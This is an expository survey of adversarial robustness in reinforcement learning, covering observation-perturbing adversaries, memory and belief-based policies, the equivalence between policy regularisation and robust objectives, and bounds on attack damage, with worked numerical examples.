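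With no adversary, the best policy moves in state 1 and stays in states 2 and 3. It earns 1 at every step, for a return of 100. The adversary can show this agent state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. The agent then picks the wrong action every time and earns nothing. An agent that tosses a coin at every step earns 50 with or without the adversary, because it responds to all observations the same way.

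Six of the eight deterministic policies respond differently to different observations, and the adversary can hold the return of each to zero. The other two always stay or always move. The table gives returns under the strongest attack and also includes a random policy that stays nine times out of ten, whatever it observes.

| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
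| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

No deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin-flip policy from all three starting states. In an ordinary MDP, for any random policy, some deterministic policy does at least as well from every state.

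The example also has no memoryless policy that is best from every starting state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as always staying does, so it could never move from either. Since the adversary can show state 1 in both, the agent must also stay whenever it sees state 1. But then an agent that starts in state 1 stays there forever and earns 0, whereas flipping the coin earns 50. The designer must therefore decide how much return from one starting state to give up for return from another.

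### Memory and beliefs about the true state

Zhang and colleagues left policies with memory to later work. In their example, an agent with memory that knows it starts in state 1 can move once and then stay forever, which earns 100 without using any observations. A memoryless agent cannot do this if the adversary shows it state 1 at every step, because it must then stay with the same probability each time. The best it can achieve from state 1 is then about 60.7.

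Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that in this example no policy is best from every starting state, even with memory. If the agent knows its starting state, some policy with memory earns 100, which requires a reward at every step. Now suppose the agent does not know where it starts and the adversary always shows state 1. The agent moves on the first step with the same probability $m$ from either state, so its expected first reward is $m$ from state 1 and $1-m$ from state 2. These cannot both be 1, so no policy earns 100 from both.

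The result depends less on the false observations than on the agent not knowing its true state. In the model of Kaplowitz and colleagues, the agent does not see its rewards. If it did, it could stay once and check whether it received a reward. If it received none, it would know it was in state 1 and could move once and then stay, losing only 1 point out of 100. Whether an agent sees rewards after deployment therefore matters in practice, though many trained agents receive none.

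If the distribution of starting states is known, this difficulty disappears for finite problems. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that a policy with the highest worst-case return then exists when both sides may use their full history, and that such policies are exactly the agent's strategies in Nash equilibria. To compute one approximately, they split each step in two, so that the adversary first chooses the observation and then the agent acts. The result is a known type of game in which one player sees everything and the other does not. An existing algorithm tightens upper and lower bounds on the game's value until they nearly meet. Every two extra steps in the game multiply the running time by 20 to 30, and a ten-step random game took about 37 minutes.

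In a twelve-step version of the Atari game Freeway, where the agent guides a chicken across a road, the agent did better when both sides had memory. Its value was 0.817 with memory on both sides, 0.759 with memory on neither, and 0.857 with no adversary. In a two-step game built to show the opposite effect, the agent's value was 0.25 without memory and 0 with it. Memory cannot hurt an agent that is free to ignore it, so the loss must come from the adversary's memory, which lets it adapt the false observations to the agent's first action. But an adversary facing a single memoryless policy gains nothing from memory, because its problem is an ordinary MDP. No single memoryless policy can therefore guarantee a return of 0.25. That is presumably the value when the agent can draw a whole policy at random before play begins.

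Full histories soon become too long to store, and a belief is a way to summarise them. If the adversary's rule is fixed and known, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, a decision process in which observations only hint at the state. Its belief $b(s)$ is the probability that the true state is $s$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; \nu(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

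The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, and the factor in front weights it by how likely the adversary was to show $o$ in that state. In the three-state example, an agent that started in state 1 and moved once is certain to be in state 2, whatever it sees.

The difficulty is that the agent does not know $\nu$. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, replace it with assumptions about what an attacker would want. Their target is the adversarial counterfactual error, $V(s_o) - U(b)$, where $V(s_o)$ is the policy's value if the observed state $s_o$ were true and no adversary existed, and $U(b)$ is its value under attack given the belief. They train on a more tractable quantity $\delta$, which adds up the differences between the reward that the observation promises and the reward expected under the belief:

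$$\delta(s_o, b) = R(s_o, a) - R(b, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s_o', b')\big]$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action. They prove that $\delta$ differs from the full error by at most $K\,\Xi\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ is the highest value of any state and $\Xi$ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the next-observation distributions predicted from $s_o$ without an attack and from the belief under attack. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $K$ can be as high as 100. If $\Xi = 0.01$, the bound is then 99, almost the whole range of possible returns. The theorem therefore guarantees little at realistic discount factors, though it does motivate the method.

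The practical method drops the history and forms a belief from the current observation alone. One version considers the states within $\epsilon$ of the observation and gives more weight to those where the agent would have acted differently, since an attacker gains most by hiding them. A refined version, A3B, also checks whether the attacker could have done more damage from a candidate state by showing a different observation. If so, it treats that state as less likely. On the simulated walker Walker2d, A3B had a return of 5,341 without an attack and 4,931 against an attacker trained on the finished agent. An agent trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, fell from 5,002 to 427. On Hopper, A3B still lost almost a third of its return. Belaire and colleagues ran some preliminary tests of beliefs over several time steps but otherwise leave them to future work. The agent needs such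 beliefs in the three-state example, because its knowledge there comes from its previous action.

### Training with a learned observation adversary

Computing the worst-case value with the recursion requires a list of all states, which is impossible for a robot with continuous sensor readings. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* instead trains a neural network as the adversary. Its method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), alternates between training the agent and the adversary as RARL does, but the adversary supplies false observations instead of applying forces. As shown above, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP when the agent is held fixed, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. Agents trained this way resisted several types of strong attack in the paper's tests.

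An adversary that plans ahead can expose weaknesses that a penalty on the agent's sensitivity to changes in its observations does not fix. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a valley with a short, narrow bridge and a longer, wider one. In fog the wide bridge is the better choice no matter how steadily the agent walks, but to learn this the agent must experience how small errors near the edge add up.

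The agent's half of the procedure has no comparable theorem. Against a fixed adversary, the agent faces a partially observable problem, for which the best reply may need memory. The best reply to one adversary may also do badly against the next. In the three-state example, suppose each side in turn finds an optimal memoryless reply. The ordinary optimal agent meets the adversary that shows state 2 in state 1, and state 1 in the other two. The agent learns to move when it sees state 2 and stay when it sees state 1, and earns 100. The adversary replies by showing state 1 in state 1, and state 2 in the other two, which brings the return back to 0. The agent then goes back to moving when it sees state 1 and staying when it sees state 2, as it did at the start. Training therefore cycles, and every agent it produces has a worst-case return of 0. ATLA takes small steps and need not cycle like this,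 but the result about the adversary doesn't rule it out.

The learned adversary may also be weaker than the strongest possible one. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) trained agents with the same alternating method against a different attacker, which first decides how to shift the agent's action and then searches for an observation that causes the shift. Each group of agents did better against the attacker it had trained with, but the margin was much larger for the new attacker. A high return against ATLA's own adversary is therefore weak evidence about an agent's worst-case return.

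Alternation also requires more runs in the environment, since the agent and the adversary each need their own. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the second set of runs by letting the adversary show any observation but penalizing it for departing from a reference distribution. The penalized adversary's value function is then the negative of the agent's, so the method can derive the adversary from the agent's own estimates. The contraction they prove again holds for a fixed agent policy. The method evaluates a policy with fewer runs, but the proof does not show that the agent improves towards a best policy.

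### When no lie changes the best action

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, approach existence from the other end and ask when the ordinary optimal policy is already robust. Their setting has continuous states and a finite set of actions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, with no adversary present. The intrinsic neighbourhood of $s$ contains the permitted observations that have the same best action:

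$$B^*(s) = \big\{\hat s \in B(s) : \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s, a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\big\}$$

The consistency assumption is that $B(s) = B^*(s)$ in every state. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption about the environment and instead let the adversary show only observations from $B^*(s)$. They call the resulting model an intrinsic SA-MDP.

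Their operator describes an agent that picks whatever action looks best in the false state and gets the value of that action in the true one:

$$(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\hat s \in B(s')} Q\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(\hat s, a')\big)\Big]$$

The operator is not a contraction, because a tiny change in $Q$ at the false state can switch the chosen action and make the value jump. Under the assumption, however, $Q^*$ is a fixed point. Every permitted $\hat s$ leads to an action that is also best in $s'$, so the minimum equals $\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$ and the equation reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation, which $Q^*$ solves. The ordinary optimal policy therefore earns the same return under attack as without it. No policy can have a worst-case return above the highest natural return, so this policy is best from every state. It is also deterministic and needs no memory.

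Li and colleagues also prove that, in smooth environments, applying the operator repeatedly brings $Q$ close to $Q^*$. An error of up to $\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}L$ can remain however many times the operator is applied, where $L$ depends on how fast rewards and transitions vary between states. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is $198\,\epsilon L$.

If the target of ordinary training is robust, the fragility of ordinary agents needs another explanation. Li and colleagues attribute it to how training measures error. They construct an MDP in which an estimate of $Q^*$ can have an arbitrarily small average error and pick the wrong action in very few states, yet an adversary can make almost any other state look like one of those. Limiting the largest error prevents this. Their training method approximates such a limit, and on four Atari games its agents earned nearly the same return with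 and without a ten-step gradient attack. This is good evidence for the method but weaker evidence that the target of ordinary training is robust, because a gradient attack may not be the strongest adversary. Even when the ordinary and robust optima coincide, training may behave differently for each objective, so *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) studies ordinary and robust policy optimisation as separate problems.

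### Does the condition assume the conflict away?

The definition of an intrinsic adversary largely removes the problem by excluding harmful lies. In the three-state example, the adversary may exchange states 2 and 3, where the best action is the same, but may not pass off state 1 as either of them, so no harmful lie remains. In the example of the car with a faulty GPS, the definition likewise excludes the dangerous errors, which are the ones that change the correct turn, but a faulty receiver can still make them.

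The 2024 assumption that states within $\epsilon$ of each other share their best actions is stronger than it looks. If a chain of steps, each no longer than $\epsilon$, connects every pair of states, then the same actions are best in every state and the agent does not need to observe anything. The assumption is nontrivial only if the states fall into clusters more than $\epsilon$ apart. This may be roughly true of video games when the adversary can change each pixel only slightly, because such a change seldom turns one real frame into another.

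Li and colleagues reply that the exceptional states are rare. They prove that every state with $B(s) \ne B^*(s)$ lies within $\epsilon$ of a tie between best actions or of a jump in $Q^*$ that changes the best action. This is because, with finitely many actions, the best action cannot change along a path without such a tie or jump. They then estimate the volume of the exceptional states at around $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of state dimensions.

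That estimate holds for isolated tie points, but where neighbouring regions have different best actions, the ties form a boundary between them, and the exceptional states fill a band on both sides of it. In a unit cube with $\epsilon = 0.01$ in each coordinate, a single tie point in ten dimensions affects about $10^{-17}$ of the volume, while a flat boundary through the middle affects 2 per cent in any number of dimensions. The example that Li and colleagues use to compare error measures has such a band, and even the exact $Q^*$ leaves a set of states of size $2\epsilon$ open to attack. Volume is also a poor guide to risk, because an adversary can steer the agent towards the band and keep it there.

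Lies near a tie do less harm if $Q^*$ varies smoothly. Suppose it changes by at most $L_Q$ per unit of distance between states. An action that is best at $\hat s$ is then at most $2L_Q\epsilon$ worse than the best action at $s$, and over a whole run the ordinary optimal policy loses at most

$$\frac{2 L_Q\, \epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

This bound does not need the consistency assumption, but it is useless near a cliff or a collision, where $L_Q$ is very large. A car heading for a post can pass it on either side, but an adversary that makes the car switch sides at every step can keep it on course for the post.

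With continuous actions, the intrinsic model gives the adversary almost no power. If the best steering angle is different at every position of the car, $B^*(s)$ contains only $s$, and the adversary cannot change the observation. The rarity argument also fails, because the best action changes gradually, without ties or jumps. Dividing the steering range into discrete levels does not solve the problem, because finer levels make more positions exceptional. On a track of length 1 with $\epsilon = 0.01$, three levels have two boundaries and make about 4 per cent of positions exceptional, while 51 evenly spaced levels make all of them exceptional. Li and colleagues also test their approach on MuJoCo robots, but their existence theorem does not cover continuous actions, which these robots use.

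The conclusion can fail there as well. Suppose an agent must match a target $s$ that stays the same throughout a run. It earns $1-(a-s)^2$ per step for action $a$ and sees a reading that may be off by up to $\epsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, always playing the target's value earns the maximum return of 100, so a policy that was best for every target would have to earn 100 on all of them. No policy can, because two nearby targets can produce the same reading and require different actions. But copying the reading loses at most $\epsilon^2$ per step, so its return is at least 99 for every target when $\epsilon = 0.1$.

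## When is training against an adversary the same as regularisation?

Regularisation that subtracts a penalty on the policy from the return can replace an adversary that changes only the rewards. An agent that maximises this penalised return also maximises its worst-case return over a set of rewards, and the form of the penalty determines that set. A penalty can replace an adversary that changes the transition probabilities too, but it then depends on the value function as well as the policy. These penalties concern how the agent spreads its choices over actions, not how far those choices shift when an observation changes.

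### From a penalty to an adversary

Many algorithms keep the policy $\pi$ close to a reference policy $\pi_0$, often the uniform one, by subtracting a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reward:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. With a penalty weight of $1/\beta$, the agent in a single state maximises $\sum_a \pi(a) r(a) - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_0)$.

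Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, find the matching adversary by convex duality, which rests on the fact that a convex function is the maximum of the linear functions lying below it. In this case the linear functions are expected reward cuts $\sum_a \pi(a)\Delta(a)$, where $\Delta(a)$ is the amount that the adversary takes off the reward for action $a$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

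$$\sum_a \pi(a)\Big[\beta\Delta(a) - \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\Big] \;\le\; \log \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{\beta \Delta(a)}$$

If the sum on the right is at most 1, its logarithm is at most 0, and the expected cut cannot exceed the penalty. The cut $\Delta(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$ equals it. Therefore

$$\sum_a \pi(a) r(a) - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_0) \;=\; \min_{\Delta}\; \sum_a \pi(a)\big[r(a) - \Delta(a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{\beta\Delta(a)} \le 1$$

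The constraint does not depend on $\pi$, so the adversary has the same moves whatever the agent does. The identity extends to a whole run if the transition probabilities stay fixed and the adversary chooses separately in each state. The identity for the run is then the sum of the single-state identities, each weighted by the expected discounted number of visits to that state.

### Two actions, worked through

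Suppose two actions have rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and the penalty has weight 1. The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{r(a)}$, which gives about 0.731 and 0.269. Its expected reward is 0.731 and its penalty is 0.111, so its penalised reward is 0.620.

The adversary's best reply lowers the first reward by $\log(0.731/0.5) \approx 0.380$ and raises the second by 0.620. Both actions now give a reward of about 0.620, so the agent is indifferent between them, as a player is at the equilibrium of rock, paper, scissors. The constraint lets the adversary lower one reward only if it raises another. It raises the second because the agent seldom takes that action, so the increase adds little to the agent's expected reward.

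| Policy | Expected reward | Penalty | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| First action with probability 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the weight is 0.1 instead of 1, the adversary can cut the first reward by at most 0.069. The best policy then takes the first action almost every time, and its worst-case reward is about 0.931.

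The constraint also shows what the guarantee leaves out. It implies that $\sum_a \pi_0(a)\Delta(a) \le 0$, so the average reward under the reference policy cannot fall in any state. A toll that a car must pay on some road however it steers is therefore outside the set. So are many changes in dynamics. For a fixed policy, replacing the transition probabilities $P$ by $\tilde P$ has the same effect on its value as changing the reward to

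$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[\tilde P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big] V(s')$$

where $V$ is the policy's value under $\tilde P$. If extra weight makes every motor command less useful in some state, all these rewards fall together there and the guarantee does not apply.

Brekelmans and colleagues plotted the adversary's reward changes in a grid world where the agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. On the square next to the pill, the adversary cuts the reward for moving to the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water. Few designers would choose to guard against that disturbance.

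### Twice regularised MDPs

A designer who already has a set in mind can work in the opposite direction and ask for its penalty. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, found it for uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions, and Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, extended the method to agents that learn from experience. Let $r_0$ and $P_0$ be the nominal model, and let the adversary add a reward change $x$ from a set $\mathcal{R}_s$ and a transition change $y$ from a set $\mathcal{P}_s$, chosen separately in each state. The worst-case value $v$ of a policy then satisfies

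$$v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r_0(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_0(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big] - \max_{x \in \mathcal{R}_s}\Big[-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,x(a)\Big] - \max_{y \in \mathcal{P}_s}\Big[-\gamma\sum_{a,s'} \pi(a \mid s)\,y(s',a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

The first maximum is the largest expected reward the adversary can remove, and it depends only on the policy. The second is the largest loss of future value, so it depends on $v$.

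Both maxima have simple formulas when the sets are balls, meaning that the Euclidean length of the change is at most $\alpha^r$ for rewards and $\alpha^P$ for transitions. The total penalty is then

$$\|\pi_s\|\,\big(\alpha^r + \gamma\,\alpha^P \|v\|\big)$$

where $\pi_s$ is the list of action probabilities in state $s$. Its length is 1 for a deterministic policy and $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an even split over $n$ actions, so the penalty favours spreading, as one would expect when the adversary has a single budget for all the actions in a state.

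The formula saves computation because it removes the need to solve a minimisation problem at every update. On a 5 by 5 grid, Derman and colleagues found an optimal policy in 0.01 seconds with the ordinary method, 0.03 seconds with the penalty, and 118.6 seconds with a robust method that solved the minimisations numerically. With neural networks on the cart-and-pole balancing task, one learning step took about 0.25, 0.8 and 7.7 milliseconds respectively. The size of the saving depends on which robust method is used for comparison. Derman and colleagues cite specialised solvers for some sets that need only a logarithmic factor more work than an ordinary update, and Iyengar's robust rounds took less than twice as long as ordinary ones.

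The balls also contain changes that no real environment could make, because the altered numbers need not be probabilities. Suppose there are 25 states, each with a single action that pays 1. No change in the transitions can affect the return, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. With $\alpha^P = 0.001$, however, the formula gives

$$v = 1 + 0.99\,v - 0.99 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{25}\; v \;\Rightarrow\; v \approx 66.9$$

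A third of the return is lost because the adversary can remove probability without adding it elsewhere. Derman and colleagues note that later work by Kumar and colleagues restricts the adversary's choices to true probability distributions, which makes the policies less conservative but takes more computation.

The convergence proof also requires the radius $\alpha^P$ to be below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{|S|})$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is about 0.001 for 100 states and 0.0001 for 10,000. Derman and colleagues don't interpret a further condition, but it amounts to requiring that $\alpha^P$ not exceed the smallest transition probability out of the state. On a grid, most squares can't be reached in one step, so the smallest probability is zero and the theorem, applied strictly, allows no uncertainty about transitions. Training on a 10 by 10 grid nevertheless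 converged with a radius of 0.01, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary.

### What maximum-entropy training covers

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards randomness by adding a bonus at each step for the policy's entropy, $\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. Soft actor-critic is a widely used example. With $n$ actions, the entropy equals $\log n$ minus the KL divergence from the uniform policy, so adding the bonus is equivalent to subtracting the KL penalty, up to a constant.

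Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, describe the rewards and dynamics against which this protects. They consider runs of $T$ steps without discounting. Their set of rewards contains every $\tilde r$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log \sum_a e^{\,r(s_t,a) - \tilde r(s_t,a)}\Big] \le \epsilon$$

Let $J_{\mathrm{ent}}(\pi; p, r)$ be the expected total of rewards and entropy bonuses under dynamics $p$. The same derivation as for the KL penalty shows that the lowest return over this set is $J_{\mathrm{ent}}(\pi; p, r) - \epsilon$. Eysenbach and Levine state the result without subtracting $\epsilon$, although their formula for the worst reward, $r - \log\pi$, corresponds to $\epsilon = 0$.

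At $\epsilon = 0$ the set does not contain the reward on which the agent trained. In the two-action example, the worst reward in the set is 1.313 for either action, but the agent earns 0.731 on its training reward. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that maximum-entropy training is not robust with respect to the training reward. Brekelmans and colleagues reject this conclusion and attribute it to analysing the entropy instead of the divergence. The two accounts give the same policy and differ only by a constant. Setting $\epsilon = \log n$ per step brings the training reward into the set and lowers the guarantee to $1.313 - 0.693 = 0.620$, the same figure as before.

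For changed dynamics, the agent must train on a more pessimistic reward,

$$\bar r = \tfrac{1}{T}\log r(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(s' \mid s,a)$$

where $r$ is positive and the last term is the entropy of the next state. The set contains all dynamics $\tilde p$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t \log \sum_{a,s'} \frac{p(s' \mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s' \mid s_t,a)}\Big] \le \epsilon$$

and the return under any of them is bounded by

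$$\min_{\tilde p}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tilde p}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;\ge\; T\, \exp\big(J_{\mathrm{ent}}(\pi; p, \bar r) - \epsilon\big)$$

The printed theorem again omits $\epsilon$, and without it the inequality can fail. For example, in a one-step problem where two actions both give a reward of 1 and lead to the same state, the printed bound is 2. But the set includes the unchanged dynamics, under which the agent receives only 1, or 1.69 with the entropy bonus that the theorem counts. Subtracting the constant repairs the bound and does not change which policy maximises it, so the main claim that maximum-entropy training on $\bar r$ maximises a lower bound on a robust objective still holds.

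The bound is less useful to someone who trains on an ordinary reward $\bar r$. If noise is equal in every state, the bound applies to a reward proportional to $e^{T\bar r}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, a difference of 0.01 in the training reward becomes a factor of about 22,000 in the reward the bound applies to.

Eysenbach and Levine's best-known experiment is evidence that randomising routes helps, but it also falls outside the theorem. A robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the experimenters then placed an obstacle in the way. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got round the obstacle, while the policy from standard training almost always hit it. The obstacle reduces the probability of some previously common movements to zero, which makes the ratio $p/\tilde p$ infinite, so no finite $\epsilon$ covers this change.

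In other tests, maximum-entropy training with a large bonus did at least as well as the two action-robust methods when the masses in the simulator changed. In a task of inserting a peg into a hole, the experimenters searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded at displacements of 1.5 to 2 centimetres, and it too failed beyond that. In a task with a puck, they moved the puck in the middle of a run, and only the policy with the largest bonus tolerated the larger shifts. Eysenbach and Levine warn that their set of disturbances differs from those usual in robust control, and that the method may not be robust to the usual ones.

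### Aversion to risk as a penalised adversary

An agent with exponential utility dislikes variable returns. If $R$ is the total reward of a run and $\theta > 0$ measures the aversion to risk, it maximises the left-hand side of

$$-\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-\theta R}\big] \;=\; \min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R] + \frac{1}{\theta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)\Big\}$$

where $P$ is the true distribution of runs and $Q$ is any other. The proof uses the same inequality as the reward case, and the minimum lies at $Q$ proportional to $P e^{-\theta R}$. This time the adversary pays the penalty: it may change the probabilities of outcomes, at a price that grows with the size of the change.

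Suppose a run has a return of 100 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is 99. With $\theta = 0.02$, the adversary raises the probability of failure from 1 to 6.9 per cent, which lowers the expected return to about 93.1. The penalty for changing the probabilities adds about 3.8, so the risk-sensitive value is 96.9.

Without discounting, the divergence over a run is the sum of contributions from each transition. For a deterministic policy, the adversary can therefore choose a new distribution over next states at every step and incur a separate penalty for each choice, which makes the problem a zero-sum Markov game. The identity also gives a guarantee for changed dynamics. If the new distribution of runs is within a divergence $\kappa$ of the old, the expected return is at least the risk-sensitive value minus $\kappa/\theta$. Unlike the KL penalty on the policy, this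 guarantee covers changes to the transitions directly. But the adversary can only reweight outcomes that already had some chance of occurring, because the divergence becomes infinite if it gives any probability to an outcome that the simulator never produces, such as a particular breakdown.

*Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2021) solves a risk-sensitive linear-quadratic problem, one with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, by solving the equivalent game against an adversary. Its algorithm provably converges to the game's equilibrium.

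Adversarial training described as "risk-sensitive" is not always equivalent to regularisation. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalise the adversary when the agent is already in a dangerous state, such as when a walking robot is about to fall. On a simulated walking task, the agent's returns were higher and less variable than with an adversary that ignored the danger. However, with this penalty the two players' rewards no longer sum to zero, so an equilibrium need not maximise the agent's worst-case return.

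### Games with uncertain rewards

RARL is a game even when the rewards are known. In *Roping in Uncertainty*, McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024) study Markov games in which each player also prepares for the worst model in an uncertainty set. They prove that the equilibria of such a game are the Nash equilibria of an ordinary game with a penalty for each player, provided that the model can be chosen separately in each state. The penalty again depends on the policies when rewards are uncertain, and also on future values when transitions are uncertain.

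Rewriting a robust game as a regularised one does not always make it easier to solve. In a zero-sum game with uncertain rewards, each player may plan for a different worst-case payoff table, and the two tables need not sum to zero. McMahan and colleagues show that any two-player game, zero-sum or not, can arise this way from a zero-sum game with one state and one step. Finding an equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard, or as hard as finding one in general games, for which no efficient algorithm is known. When the transitions are uncertain, the problem is already this hard with two states and two steps.

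The difficulty comes from penalties that multiply one player's policy by the other's. If the penalty is a sum of suitable convex terms, one for each player, the regularised game is still zero-sum and solvable in polynomial time. Entropy and KL penalties have this form, as do the penalties for some ball-shaped uncertainty sets but not others. A designer who wants robustness on both sides of a RARL game therefore has a computational reason to choose the penalty first and accept the uncertainty set it implies.

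### From the objective to a trained network

The KL guarantee holds for every policy, not only the best one. A trained network's return on any reward in the set is at least its return on the original reward minus its penalty. A poorly trained network therefore still has a valid bound, but a low one. The equivalence does not show that gradient steps reach the policy with the highest bound. The bound is also only as reliable as the user's estimate of the network's penalised return.

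The guarantee also applies only to the random policy. If the user always takes the more likely action after training, the worst-case reward in the two-action example drops from 0.620 to 0.307.

Large problems can change the penalty because it has to be approximated. The formula of Derman and colleagues uses the length of the value function over all states, which can't be computed for a robot with continuous sensor readings. Their neural-network version instead sums squared values over a random batch of stored states, so the batch size affects the penalty and therefore the implied uncertainty set. On three simple control tasks, the resulting agents tolerated changed physics about as well as agents trained with the slower robust method, and usually better than ordinary agents. When the mass of the balanced pole changed, all three kinds of agent did about equally well.

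*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of rewards, there is a single reward for which maximum-entropy training yields a policy with the best worst-case return over the set. This equivalence is exact but doesn't help with training, because the single reward is $\log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the robust policy the designer is trying to find.

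## How much return can an attack on observations remove?

An adversary that falsifies observations can reduce an agent's return by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average distance between the agent's action distributions on true and false observations, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that constant is 20,000, so the bound is informative only if false observations barely change the agent's action distribution. It is still the main theoretical reason for penalising such changes during training.

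### The gap as a difference between two policies

Let $\nu^*$ be the strongest adversary against a policy $\pi$. Together, $\pi$ and $\nu^*$ act on the true state $s$ like one ordinary policy, $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid \nu^*(s))$. The worst-case return of $\pi$ is the natural return of $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$, so the performance gap is the difference between the natural returns of $\pi$ and $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ in the same MDP.

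To calculate it, suppose the adversary stays away for the first $t$ steps and attacks at every step after that. If it starts one step later, the agent gains

$$\sum_a \big[\pi(a \mid s) - \pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a \mid s)\big]\, Q^{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)$$

in the state $s$ that it has reached, where $Q^{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)$ is the return from taking $a$ now and facing the attack afterwards. Adding up these discounted gains over all $t$ takes the adversary from attacking always to attacking never:

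$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\Big[\sum_a \big(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a \mid s)\big)\, Q^{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)\Big]$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ is the share of discounted time that the undisturbed agent spends in $s$. The identity is equivalent to the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002.

Now write $D(s)$ for the largest total variation distance between $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)$ over all $\hat s$ in $B(s)$. The attack moves at most $D(s)$ of the probability from some actions to others, and no two values of $Q^{\mathrm{wc}}$ differ by more than $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Hence

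$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}) \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\big[D(s)\big]$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the adversary's ability to act at every step, and the other from the fact that a single wrong action can reduce all later rewards. The average covers only states that the undisturbed agent visits. This is enough because the adversary can lead the agent to other states only by first changing an action in one of these, and the bound already counts such a change as doing the greatest possible damage.

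### The constant and its correction

Zhang and colleagues published a similar bound in 2020. It uses the largest $D(s)$ over all states instead of the average, and its constant is $2\big[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\big]R_{\max}$. Andam and colleagues found in 2026 that the derivation had dropped a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the first term. Restoring it changes the bracket to $1/(1-\gamma) + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which equals $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The table compares the constants for rewards between −1 and 1.

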